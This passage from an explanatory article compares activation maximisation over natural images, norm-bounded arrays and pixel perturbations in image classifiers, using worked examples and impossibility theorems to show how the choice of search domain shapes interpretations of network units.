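# Activation maximisation over natural images and over pixel perturbations: how the choice of domain changes the interpretation

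## What activation maximisation is and how its domain is chosen

Activation maximisation is a technique for interpreting part of an artificial neural network by finding the input that makes that part respond most strongly. If pictures of dog fur activate some part of an image classifier more than any other pictures do, a researcher may describe that part as a dog fur detector. The approach is modelled on experiments in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) recounts how Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations.

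A researcher can compute an artificial network's response to any picture, so has to decide which pictures to search: real photographs, slightly altered copies of one photograph, or every image that a grid of pixels can hold. These searches can return quite different pictures for the same part of the network, and so lead to different descriptions of that part.

### Units and activations

A digital image is a list of numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a common size for classifiers, has 150,528 of them. Each layer of the network turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output, such as a score for each class of object. A *unit* is any single number inside the network whose response someone wants to explain. Its *activation*, a(x), is its value for the input x. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) define a "neural representation" in the same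 way, as a function from inputs to real numbers. The definition covers the whole computation from the pixels to that number, not just the last step.

A single neuron fits this definition, and so does a channel of a convolutional network. The network computes a channel by applying the same small filter at every position in the image, which produces a map of numbers. The researcher has to reduce this map to one number by taking its average or its maximum. A class output is also a unit. Researchers usually use the raw score for the class instead of the probability that the network derives from it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that an image can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

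Recent work often studies sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations. A second network, the sparse autoencoder, finds these directions by learning to reconstruct the activations from a few active components. According to *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, such directions correspond to single features of the input more closely than individual neurons do.

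Activation maximisation finds inputs that strongly activate a unit, but it does not show whether or how later layers use that activation. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that how strongly an input activates a unit does not always match how useful the unit is to the network's prediction for that input.

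### Four kinds of domain

Once the unit is settled, the task is to find

x* = argmax a(x), over all x in D

where argmax stands for the input at which a(x) is highest, and D, the *domain*, is the set of inputs that the search may consider. The weights of the network stay fixed and only the input varies. It follows from the formula that a domain can never have a lower maximum than a smaller domain inside it. An image that excites a unit ten times as much as any photograph is therefore not a better explanation on that account, since the higher number may come only from the larger set.

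The simplest domain is a finite set of photographs, usually a network's training images or a held-out set of similar ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, formulated the problem this way, using held-out images. A real image that activates a unit strongly is called a *dataset example*. Researchers normally look at several, because the single best image may be atypical. Nguyen and colleagues describe using the top nine as common practice, while Bykov and colleagues divide the dataset into blocks and take the best image from each. In a recent use of the method, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) interprets features of an aircraft classifier from the image patches that activate them most.

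Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation as a general optimisation problem in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and saw no need to restrict the search to existing images. Their domain was every array of pixel values with a given norm, ‖x‖ = ρ. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The usual one, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. A limit on size is necessary because a unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the pixels, and doubling every pixel doubles that sum, so without a limit there is no maximum. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) sets the norm to one for this reason. Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S is the class score and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

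A *perturbation ball* is the set of all images within a fixed distance of a starting image, normally a photograph. The distance is the norm of the difference between the two images, and the choice of norm affects which changes the ball allows. An L2 ball allows a fairly large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. An L-infinity ball of radius ε contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a radius of 0.007 for the classifier GoogLeNet, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image and was too small a change to see. This domain is best known as the source of adversarial examples, images with imperceptible alterations that cause a network to misclassify them.

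The largest domain in common use is every pixel array with values in an allowed range, such as 0 to 1. Its definition doesn't depend on any photographs. Researchers often call a search over this domain unconstrained, although the range is itself a constraint.

A norm bound limits the size of an input but not its appearance, so it doesn't restrict the search to images that look like photographs. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves its L2 norm unchanged, but the result looks like static. A norm bound also doesn't guarantee valid pixel values. Erhan and colleagues scaled their images to the average norm of the training data but let individual values fall outside the valid range. When they forced the values back between 0 and 1 for images of handwritten digits, the results got worse.

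A penalty on the norm visibly affects the image because it favours inputs near zero. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and colours, which often still looks unnatural.

Norm-bounded and unconstrained domains therefore both contain images unlike any photograph, and these vastly outnumber the photographs. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) even calls it inevitable that unconstrained optimisation ends at such an image. Many researchers add a prior, meaning a penalty, parameterisation or generator that steers the search towards images resembling natural ones. By contrast, every image in a small perturbation ball around a photograph looks like that photograph to a person, even though its particular pattern of faint changes may occur in no photograph.

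### How the search works

When the domain is a dataset, the researcher runs every image through the network, records the unit's activation, and sorts the images by activation. This finds the exact maximum over the dataset, and a single pass through the images gives the activations of all the network's units.

A continuous domain has too many images to list, so activation maximisation searches it by gradient ascent. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides the search into four steps: start from a random image, compute the gradient, update the image and stop. A bounded domain needs an extra step, listed fourth below.

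1. Start from an image x₀, usually one with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of a(x), which states for each pixel how fast the activation would change if that pixel changed a little. Backpropagation, the calculation that also serves to train networks, supplies this in one backward pass.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
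4. If the image has left the domain, bring it back. For a fixed norm this means rescaling the whole image. For an L-infinity ball or a pixel range it means clipping each pixel to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

The starting image depends on the domain. Simonyan and colleagues started from an array of zeros and added the average training image to the result, because they had trained their network on images with that average subtracted. For a perturbation ball, the natural starting image is the photograph at its centre.

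Gradient ascent guarantees less than sorting does, because it stops where no small step increases the activation, and a higher maximum may exist elsewhere. To test how much this mattered, Erhan and colleagues ran the ascent from nine random starts for each unit and kept the best result. They used small networks of two types common at the time, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders. They were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 by 12. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the results no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple.

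Later work found more agreement between random starts than they had feared. Nguyen and colleagues report in their 2019 survey that, in networks trained on full-sized photographs, different starts often converge to similar images. They count this as a drawback, because a unit may respond to several kinds of thing and the ascent keeps finding the same one.

The update rule has hardly changed. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) apply it for 1,000 steps to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a design that processes an image as a set of patches). They optimise the image's frequency components because, they warn, optimising raw pixels tends to produce high-frequency noise far from natural images. *SALVE* (2025) runs the ascent from random noise on sparse autoencoder features, penalising large pixel values and abrupt differences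 between neighbouring pixels.

### An example with three pixels

A unit small enough to work out by hand shows how much the domain matters. Let an image have three pixels, and let the unit be

a(x) = x₁ + 3·x₃

so that its weights are 1, 0 and 3. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, either both 1 or both −1, while x₃ is only ever 0.01 or −0.01. One can think of x₁ as a bird, x₂ as the branch on which it always sits, and x₃ as a texture almost too faint to see. The allowed range for each pixel runs from −2 to 2.

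| Domain | Best input | Activation | Part due to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four images in the data | (1, 1, 0.01) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| L2 ball of radius 1 around zero | about (0.32, 0, 0.95) | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around the best dataset example | (1.1, any permitted value, 0.11) | 1.43 | 0.3 of the 0.4 gained |
| All pixel arrays in the range | (2, any permitted value, 2) | 8 | 6 |

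The four images in the data give activations of 1.03, 0.97, −0.97 and −1.03. In the image with the highest activation, x₁ and x₂ are bright and the third pixel is nearly blank. Of the two bright pixels, only x₁ excites the unit. The pixel x₂ has a weight of zero and is a *correlate*, meaning that it appears together with what excites the unit but does not itself excite it. Anyone who looks at the image will conclude that both pixels excite the unit, and more dataset examples would not expose the mistake, since the two pixels agree in every image. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with real photographs, where a picture of a bird on a branch may activate a unit and leave it unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

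In the L2 ball the answer is nearly the reverse. For a weighted sum and a fixed norm, the best input points along the weights, as Erhan and colleagues note for any unit in a network's first layer. Here the weights (1, 0, 3) have norm √10, or about 3.16, so the best input of norm 1 is (0.32, 0, 0.95). Gradient ascent from (0.6, 0.8, 0), with a step size of 0.5 and rescaling to norm 1 after each step, nearly reaches it in three steps. The activation goes from 0.6 to 2.77, then 3.10, then 3.15, while x₂ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.06. The resulting picture is mostly x₃, and a reader will conclude that x₃ is what excites the unit.

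The best input is still unnatural when the radius is raised to about 1.41, the norm of the images in the data. It is then (0.45, 0, 1.34), with an activation of 4.47, more than four times what the real images produce. Its third pixel is 134 times as bright as the third pixel of any image in the data.

The L-infinity ball starts from the best dataset example and lets each pixel move by up to 0.1. The activation rises most when x₁ and x₃ both increase by the full amount, which adds 0.1 from x₁ and 0.3 from x₃. Three quarters of the rise therefore comes from x₃, which contributed only 3 per cent of the activation before. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that a weighted sum increases most when each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the increase is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Since every pixel has the same allowance, each contributes in proportion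 to the size of its weight, regardless of its usual brightness. In an L2 ball of the same radius, the contributions would be proportional to the squared weights, so nine tenths of the rise would come from x₃.

The effect is small with three pixels but grows with the number of pixels. In an image of 150,528 values, a perturbation within a radius of 0.007 can raise the activation of a weighted sum by more than a thousand times the average size of a weight, though no single value changes visibly.

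Over the full range, the optimum sets x₁ and x₃ equally bright, which hides that one counts three times as much as the other. Because x₂ has no effect, gradient ascent with clipping leaves it at its random starting value. A single picture from this search could therefore make x₂ look relevant too, and only comparing several starts would show that its value is arbitrary.

### What excites the unit, and what the unit computes

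Every row of the table is a correct solution to its own problem. The solutions conflict when someone reads one as "the meaning of the unit", because that phrase can refer to either what excites the unit on real data or what the unit computes.

Photographs are the better domain for finding what excites the unit on real data. In the example, the sign of x₁ alone predicts every activation in the data to within 0.03. Describing the unit as a detector of x₃ would be useless for this purpose, since x₃ hardly changes the activation on any real image. However, x₂ predicts the activation just as well as x₁, so searching photographs identifies features that accompany a high activation, perhaps only some of which cause it.

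To describe what the unit computes, we need to know how a(x) depends on each pixel, including in combinations that never occur in the data. Searching over pixel arrays shows this better than searching the dataset, because it can change x₁ without changing x₂. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give as their main argument for optimisation that it separates the causes of a response from things that only correlate with them. This matters in practice when the inputs change. If a new camera let x₃ vary between −1 and 1, that pixel would become the main influence on the unit, and the dataset search would not have revealed this. Szegedy and colleagues noted the same limitation in their own search over held-out images, which "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain".

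Searching a perturbation ball also helps show what the unit computes, but only near one real image. The search starts at that image and then breaks the correlations among its pixels. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum. At one end is unregularised optimisation, which avoids misleading correlations but is less connected to real use. At the other end are dataset examples, which are realistic but may mislead through correlation.

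The three-pixel unit is an easy case for pixel optimisation because it is linear. Its weights are the same everywhere, so a search far from the data finds the same weights that apply near the data. Units deep in a network are not linear, and their gradients change from one image to another. Simonyan and colleagues could treat a class score as a weighted sum only near a given image, with different weights for each image. For such a unit, the pixel array that maximises its activation shows what the unit computes at one point, which may be far from every photograph, and the unit may behave differently on photographs.

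## Theory: what a maximum over each domain can reveal

A linear unit outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x, where w is the list of weights. For such a unit, searching natural images differs from searching all pixel arrays only through the covariance matrix Σ of the data, which describes how the pixels vary together. The entry for a pair of pixels is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the diagonal holds each pixel's variance.

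### The best input for a linear unit

On a sphere of radius ρ, w·x equals ρ‖w‖ times the cosine of the angle between x and w, so the best input points along w, as in the three-pixel example, and its activation is ρ‖w‖. Together, this input and its activation determine every weight. With ρ = 1 in that example, multiplying the best input (0.32, 0, 0.95) by its activation of 3.16 gives the weights (1, 0, 3). An L2 ball around a photograph is just as informative, because the change that raises the activation most is a step along w, whichever photograph is at the centre.

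A sphere extends equally far in every direction, but real data vary much more in some directions than in others. An ellipsoid can match their shape. It is the set of inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z with ‖z‖ ≤ r, where Σ^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is Σ. If the data have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, all inputs on the surface of this ellipsoid are equally probable. The best input follows in three steps:

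1. Substituting for x turns the activation into (Σ^(1/2)w)·z.
2. Since z ranges over an ordinary ball, the best z points along Σ^(1/2)w, by the same argument as for the sphere.
3. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) again converts z back into x, so the best x points along Σw.

In the three-pixel data, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The third pixel, x₃, has variance 0.0001 and is uncorrelated with the others. This gives Σw = (1, 1, 0.0003), and with r = 1 the best input is almost exactly this vector. In that input, x₂ is as bright as x₁ although it has no effect on the unit, and x₃, which has the largest weight, is close to zero.

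Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one pixel and the unit's activation, so a search over a domain shaped like the data produces a picture of whatever accompanies a high activation. The pictures along w and Σw agree if the pixels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Photographs do not meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness.

A feature can also appear in the picture even though it lowers the activation. If the weights were (1, −0.5, 0), Σw would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and x₂ would look like a cause of the response even though it suppresses it. Different units can also produce the same picture. A unit with weights (0, 1, 3) responds to the branch instead of the bird, yet its Σw is also (1, 1, 0.0003).

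### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear models to read mental states from brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) asked when the weights of such a model can support conclusions about the brain. The weights are called a *filter*, which extracts a signal from the recordings, and the corresponding *pattern* describes how that signal appears in each recording channel. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives their formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a model with a single output, the pattern is Σw divided by the output's variance, so it points in the same direction as the best input over the ellipsoid.

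Suppose one channel records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the same noise. A model can isolate the signal by subtracting the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If signal and noise both have variance 1, the pattern Σw is (1, 0). The weights are equally large for both channels, although the second contains no signal, while the pattern correctly leaves the second out. For this reason, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converted its weights into patterns before comparing brain regions.

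In neuroimaging the pattern is usually the better answer because the question is about the brain. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove tissue. Someone interpreting a unit in an artificial network is asking about the model itself, so the subtraction is part of what the unit computes, and a picture of the pattern would not show it.

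### What a maximum and a minimum determine

A spherical domain and a linear unit are both unusually favourable cases. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined more generally what a researcher can predict about a unit's response to other inputs from knowing which input activates it most.

In the set-up, pixel values and activations both range from 0 to 1. The researcher receives the exact highest and lowest activations and an input that produces each. This favours activation maximisation, because gradient ascent may find only a local maximum. A *decoder* is any rule that uses these two activations and two inputs to predict the activation for every possible input. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and true activation at any input.

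A trivial decoder that always predicts the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any unit and any decoder, there is a unit with the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs, for which the decoder errs by at least half the range.

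The proof needs only one pixel. Let the activation be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and consider two units that fit these facts:

- Unit f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs in a straight line to 1.
- Unit g climbs in a straight line to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there.

At x = 0.5, f outputs 0 and g outputs 1. The decoder has received the same information about both, so it must make the same prediction for both and will be wrong by at least 0.5 on at least one of them. The flat stretches mean that each function reaches its maximum and minimum at many inputs, but the problem doesn't depend on this. If f passed through 0.01 and g through 0.99 at x = 0.5, each would reach its maximum and minimum at only one input, and the decoder would still be wrong by at least 0.49 on at least one of them.

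Both units are very simple. Their activation never falls as x rises, and their graphs consist of straight pieces, so a large enough neural network can reproduce them exactly. Training doesn't rule out either unit, because for each one there is a distribution of labelled data that the unit fits better than any other function does. The pair is also a counterexample for the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

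Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly restrictive assumptions about the unit:

| What the researcher knows about the unit | Error that no decoder can guarantee to beat, as a share of the range | Can a decoder tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | 1/2 | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as pixels brighten | 1/2 | No |
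| It is convex (its graph never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | 1/4 | No |
| It has a known Lipschitz constant L (a limit on its steepness) | 1/2 unless L is small | Only if L is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several pixels | 1/2 in the worst case | No |
| It is affine, with one pixel | 0 | Yes |
| It is constant | 0 | Yes |

The last two rows follow because two points determine a straight line and a constant unit has only one value. Convexity helps a little because the graph must stay on or below the line from the minimum to the maximum. In the one-pixel example, the graph's height at x = 0.5 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so even the best estimate can be off by as much as 0.25.

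A Lipschitz constant of L means that changing every pixel by at most δ changes the activation by at most Lδ. If L is 1 in the one-pixel example, the activation must rise steadily from 0 to 1, so every value is known. If L is 1.5, a decoder can still tell which extreme is nearer, except in the middle third of the range. If L is 2 or more, both f and g are possible. Image classifiers normally have a much larger L. For example, if changing each pixel by at most 0.007 can raise a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, L is at least 114.

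The result for affine units with several pixels differs from the result on the sphere because the domains have different shapes. On the sphere, one image and its activation revealed every weight. When each pixel has its own fixed range, the best input shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes, as in the full-range search of the three-pixel example. Over the range from −2 to 2, the units x₁ + 3x₃ and 3x₁ + x₃ both reach their maximum of 8 when x₁ and x₃ are 2, and their minimum of −8 when both are −2. But when x₁ is 2 and x₃ is −2, the first unit outputs −4 and the second outputs 4. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their negative result for affine units depends on bounded pixels, and that adding a penalty to the search could remove the problem.

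Another of their results concerns two domains that don't overlap. Suppose that an extra unit e can tell photographs from the images that arise during optimisation, with e(x) = 1 for photographs and 0 for the others. Take any two units u and v whose activations lie between 0 and k, and combine them as

a(x) = max(0, u(x) − k·e(x)) + max(0, v(x) + k·e(x) − k)

The combined unit outputs v(x) for a photograph, because the first term is zero, and u(x) for an image from the optimisation, because the second term is zero. It could therefore respond to feathers in photographs while every synthetic image of it showed a doughnut. In principle, then, the maximum over one domain can give no information about the unit's behaviour on another. Ordinary networks are not deliberately built with such a switch, but Geirhos and colleagues found that, in much of an unmodified classifier, synthetic images and photographs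 of the same class activate largely different units.

### How much the theorems rule out

These worst-case results show that a decoder must fail somewhere for some possible unit, but not how often it fails for the units that training produces. A large error at one input also does not imply a large error at most inputs. A decoder that guesses a straight line from the minimum to the maximum has a worst error of 0.5 on both f and g, the same as the midpoint guess. However, its average error over all values of x is 0.25 for both units, compared with 0.375 for the midpoint guess, so knowing the locations of the maximum and minimum does reduce the average error in this case.

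Geirhos and colleagues discuss this limitation. Their counterexamples are at least simple functions that a network could easily learn, and each belongs to a large family of similar ones. Estimating how often such functions occur would require knowing which functions training tends to produce on real data, which they leave as an open problem. They also see no contradiction between their theorems and the finding that people can predict some responses from synthetic images better than chance, because a person's assumptions may suit the units tested. The theorems imply that other units exist for which the same assumptions would mislead, and that the images alone do not show which kind of unit a person is looking at.

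The theorems also require predictions for every pixel array, including static that no camera will ever record. A researcher who only wants to know how a unit responds to photographs has an easier task, but dataset examples don't guarantee success there either.

### Units that share their top photographs

Geirhos and colleagues expect their argument to extend to dataset examples, and it is possible to build a case explicitly. Let h be a unit whose nine most activating photographs all show dog fur. Let c be a unit that responds to cars, with activations between 0 and 1. Choose a threshold t between the ninth and tenth highest activations of h, and define a new unit

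b(x) = K·max(0, h(x) − t) + c(x)

If K is large enough, b has the same nine top photographs as h, in the same order. For every other photograph in the dataset, the first term is zero and b responds only to cars. A researcher who looks at the top nine will describe both units as dog fur detectors, which is wrong for b on all but nine photographs.

Training is unlikely to produce a unit as contrived as this, but a milder version is quite plausible. A polysemantic unit, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, might respond strongly to fur and more weakly to cars. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine images may reflect only one of the kinds of feature that excite a unit. Looking at images from the middle of the ranking as well as the top would reveal the cars. This takes little extra computation, because a dataset search already computes the activation for every photograph.

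No such remedy exists for units that agree on the whole dataset. In the three-pixel data, x₁ + 3x₃ and x₂ + 3x₃ have identical activations on all four images, so they rank the images identically. They differ on the input (1, −1, 0), a bird without its branch, where the first gives 1 and the second gives −1.

### From one best image to a distribution of images

One image reveals little about a unit, so an alternative is to describe a range of images that activate it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues do this in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (preprint, May 2026). They start from the natural image distribution p(x) and look for a second distribution, q(x), whose images activate the unit strongly, a property they call faithfulness. They also want q to stay as close as possible to p, so that people can recognise what the images show. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler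 (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images from q, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The first requirement has two versions. In the hard version, every image from q must have an activation above a threshold m. The closest such distribution to p is p with everything below the threshold removed, which Zhou and colleagues call the truncated distribution. A dataset search that keeps only the most activating photographs approximates it.

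The soft version demands only that the average activation reach m. The solution is the tilted distribution

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β·a(x)) / Z

where β controls the strength of the tilt and Z scales the total probability to one. Every natural image remains possible, but strongly activating images become more likely. To see why this is the solution, let r be any other distribution. Its divergence from p equals its divergence from q, plus β times its average activation, minus log Z. The average activation must be at least m, and the divergence from q cannot be negative, so the total is lowest when r is q itself.

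Zhou and colleagues identify three weaknesses of truncation. The first is *boundary bias*, which means that when the threshold is high, many of the surviving images only just exceed it. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 28 per cent of the images above a threshold of 3 are below 3.1. In the tilted distribution with the same average activation as the truncated one, only about 6 per cent of the images above 3 are below 3.1. But about 39 per cent of all images in the tilted distribution are below 3, so someone who looks at a few samples will also see more weakly activating images.

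The second weakness is *threshold instability*. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.1 removes the same 28 per cent of images. However small the increase, the KL divergence from the old truncated distribution to the new one is infinite, because some images that were possible have become impossible. This overstates the practical problem, because a tiny increase removes very few images. A fairer measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. For Gaussian activations, a small rise in the average activation changes the truncated distribution by this measure about three times as much as the tilted one at a threshold of 0, and about nine times as much at a threshold of 3.

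Third, at the same average activation, the tilted distribution is never further from p than the truncated one. This follows from the definition, because the tilted distribution is the closest to p that meets the soft requirement, and the truncated distribution also meets it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference an "interpretability gap", but the theorem is about statistical distance, not whether people understand the images.

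They tested the three claims on artificial data with two dimensions. Their p consisted of four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square. The activation depended only on direction from the centre, rising from 0 towards one corner to 8 towards the opposite corner. They adjusted both distributions to the same average activation and measured the results:

| Average activation | Distribution | Share of images just above the threshold | Distance from p | Change after a small rise in average activation |
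|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Truncated | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilted | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Truncated | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilted | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Truncated | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilted | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

The last two columns give total variation distances. The tilted distribution does better on every measure, although the boundary bias is small throughout and almost identical for the two distributions at an average activation of 5. The bias is small partly because these truncations were mild. The distance between p and a truncated version of it equals the share of p that the truncation removes, so the experiment kept about 80, 58 and 38 per cent of the data. The theory suggests that boundary bias could be much worse in a far more selective search, such as one that keeps nine images out of a million, but this experiment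 doesn't test that.

### Optimisation as a search for the most probable image

The same framework covers searches over pixels. With a penalty R(x), the search maximises a(x) − λR(x), and the result is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior assumption about which images are likely. Nguyen and colleagues had interpreted earlier methods this way, noting that a search without a prior treats all images as equally likely and that a penalty on the L2 norm assumes a Gaussian distribution centred on a blank image.

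Zhou and colleagues object that the most probable image can be unlike a typical one. Under a Gaussian distribution with d independent pixels of variance 1, the most probable image is blank, but nearly every image drawn from the distribution is noise with a norm close to √d. The probability of drawing an image with less than half that norm is at most exp(−9d/64), which is exp(−21,168) for 150,528 pixel values. Photographs don't follow such a simple distribution, but the example helps explain why a search with a norm penalty produces mostly grey pictures.

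These pictures may still be good explanations even if they don't resemble typical samples. A grey region can correctly indicate that those pixels have little effect on the unit, whereas a typical sample would fill the region with detail unrelated to the activation. The lack of resemblance is a problem when someone treats the picture as an example of what the unit responds to in practice.

In a second experiment on the four clusters, Zhou and colleagues compared a search over a finite sample, penalised optimisation and a sampler based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Optimisation ended up far from p, but the penalty was R(x) = −x₂, which rewards points for lying higher on the vertical axis and is unrelated to the clusters. The experiment confirms that a poorly chosen prior distorts the result, but it provides little evidence about penalties designed to favour natural-looking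 images.

### Why an ideal natural prior still shows correlates

Suppose that someone did have a perfect model of the natural image distribution and could sample from the tilted distribution exactly. For Gaussian data centred on zero and a linear unit, it is possible to work out what the samples would look like. Multiplying the Gaussian density by exp(βw·x) gives an expression proportional to

exp(−½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + βw·x)

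and completing the square turns this into

exp(−½(x − βΣw)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − βΣw))

apart from a constant factor. This is another Gaussian distribution with the same covariance and a mean of βΣw. As the tilt grows stronger, the average image moves along Σw, the direction in which correlates appear as prominently as causes. The most probable image is also βΣw, so optimisation with a perfect prior would give the same answer as sampling.

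The three-pixel data are not Gaussian, but a direct calculation gives nearly the same result. With β = 1, the four images have probabilities of about 0.45, 0.43, 0.06 and 0.06, and their average is (0.76, 0.76, 0.0003). The branch is exactly as bright as the bird in this average, and increasing β brightens both equally.

The same problem arises with nonlinear units. For Gaussian data and any smooth unit, the mean of the tilted distribution is βΣg, where g is the unit's average gradient over that distribution. A pixel that has no effect on the unit therefore still appears in the average image if it correlates with pixels that do.

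The difficulty is that Zhou and colleagues' definition of faithfulness requires images to activate the unit strongly, but does not require everything in the image to contribute to the activation. An image of a bird on a branch can meet this definition even if only the bird contributes. They acknowledge a related limitation, that a natural prior may favour realistic images and miss unnatural evidence relevant to the model.

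When correlations are imperfect, natural images contain enough information to separate causes from correlates. If some photographs show birds without branches, comparing the unit's activations on those with its activations on photographs of birds on branches reveals which of the two matters. For a linear unit whose Σ has an inverse, multiplying the covariances between pixels and activation by Σ⁻¹ recovers w exactly. But this calculation uses weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones, and a search for the maximum discards the weak ones.

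## Evidence from dataset searches

In the three-pixel data, the bird and the branch always appear together, so searching the dataset cannot show which of them excites the unit. Real photographs are more varied, so experiments are needed to measure how badly the top images mislead people in practice.

### The case for real images

A dataset example shows that at least one real photograph activates the unit to the measured level. If the dataset resembles the images the network will process in use, its top examples also show what will strongly activate the unit there. A synthetic image does not guarantee that any photograph would activate the unit as strongly, or that the network will encounter anything like it in use.

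A dataset search also needs no prior. Olah and colleagues warn that when a generator trained on photographs makes the synthetic image, it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. In a dataset search, the network determines which photograph ranks highest but has no effect on what the photograph shows. People can easily recognise the photograph's content, but some of it may have nothing to do with the unit.

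A dataset of photographs also offers variety, with many different images that activate the unit strongly, moderately or weakly. Optimisation usually yields one extreme example, or two if the researcher also minimises the activation.

The main drawback is that a search can return only what the dataset contains, so it will miss a trigger planted in the network if no image includes it. *ADAPT* points out that the searched datasets are usually smaller than the training data, so they contain fewer examples of what a given unit responds to.

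### Causes and correlates in photographs

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation avoids showing things that merely correlate with what activates a unit. Gradient ascent changes a pixel only if the change affects the activation, so objects irrelevant to the unit should not appear, whereas a photograph can include them. To support this argument, they show dataset examples beside synthetic images for a few chosen units. The comparison illustrates the problem of correlated objects in photographs but doesn't measure how common it is.

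One of their examples shows that a single synthetic image can mislead in the same way. The image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images at once, with a *diversity term* that rewards differences between the images. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, but fur texture remained. Dataset examples broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur texture, though one showed a spoon whose texture and colour were similar enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

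The spoon example is also the best reply to the argument against photographs. In a large and varied dataset, some images will contain the cause without the things that usually appear with it. The stronger the correlation, the more images a person must see to find one of these. Suppose that a unit responds only to birds, and that 95 per cent of bird photographs include a branch. If the branch has no influence on the ranking, the probability that all of the top nine images include a branch is about 63 per cent. For the top fifty, it is about 8 per cent.

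Cropping the photographs also helps. A unit in a convolutional network depends only on one region of the image, called its receptive field. In early layers this region is small, so cropping to it removes most of the irrelevant content. Near the output it may cover the whole image. In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every other patch from the first layer. Researchers can still crop to the patches with the highest activation, but this shows only where the unit responds, and several properties may be present in the same place.

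In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found that two sparse autoencoder features of image models could activate on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images while representing different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Texture and colour are similarly hard to separate, because no crop can keep one and remove the other.

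Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well correlates can stand in for an object in real photographs. They studied directions in the activations of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, using this procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on the network's activations to distinguish 50 photographs that contain a concept, such as a horse, from 50 that do not.
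2. Collect photographs without a horse that this classifier wrongly labels as containing one.
3. Train a second classifier to distinguish these false positives from other photographs without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on new photographs with and without horses.

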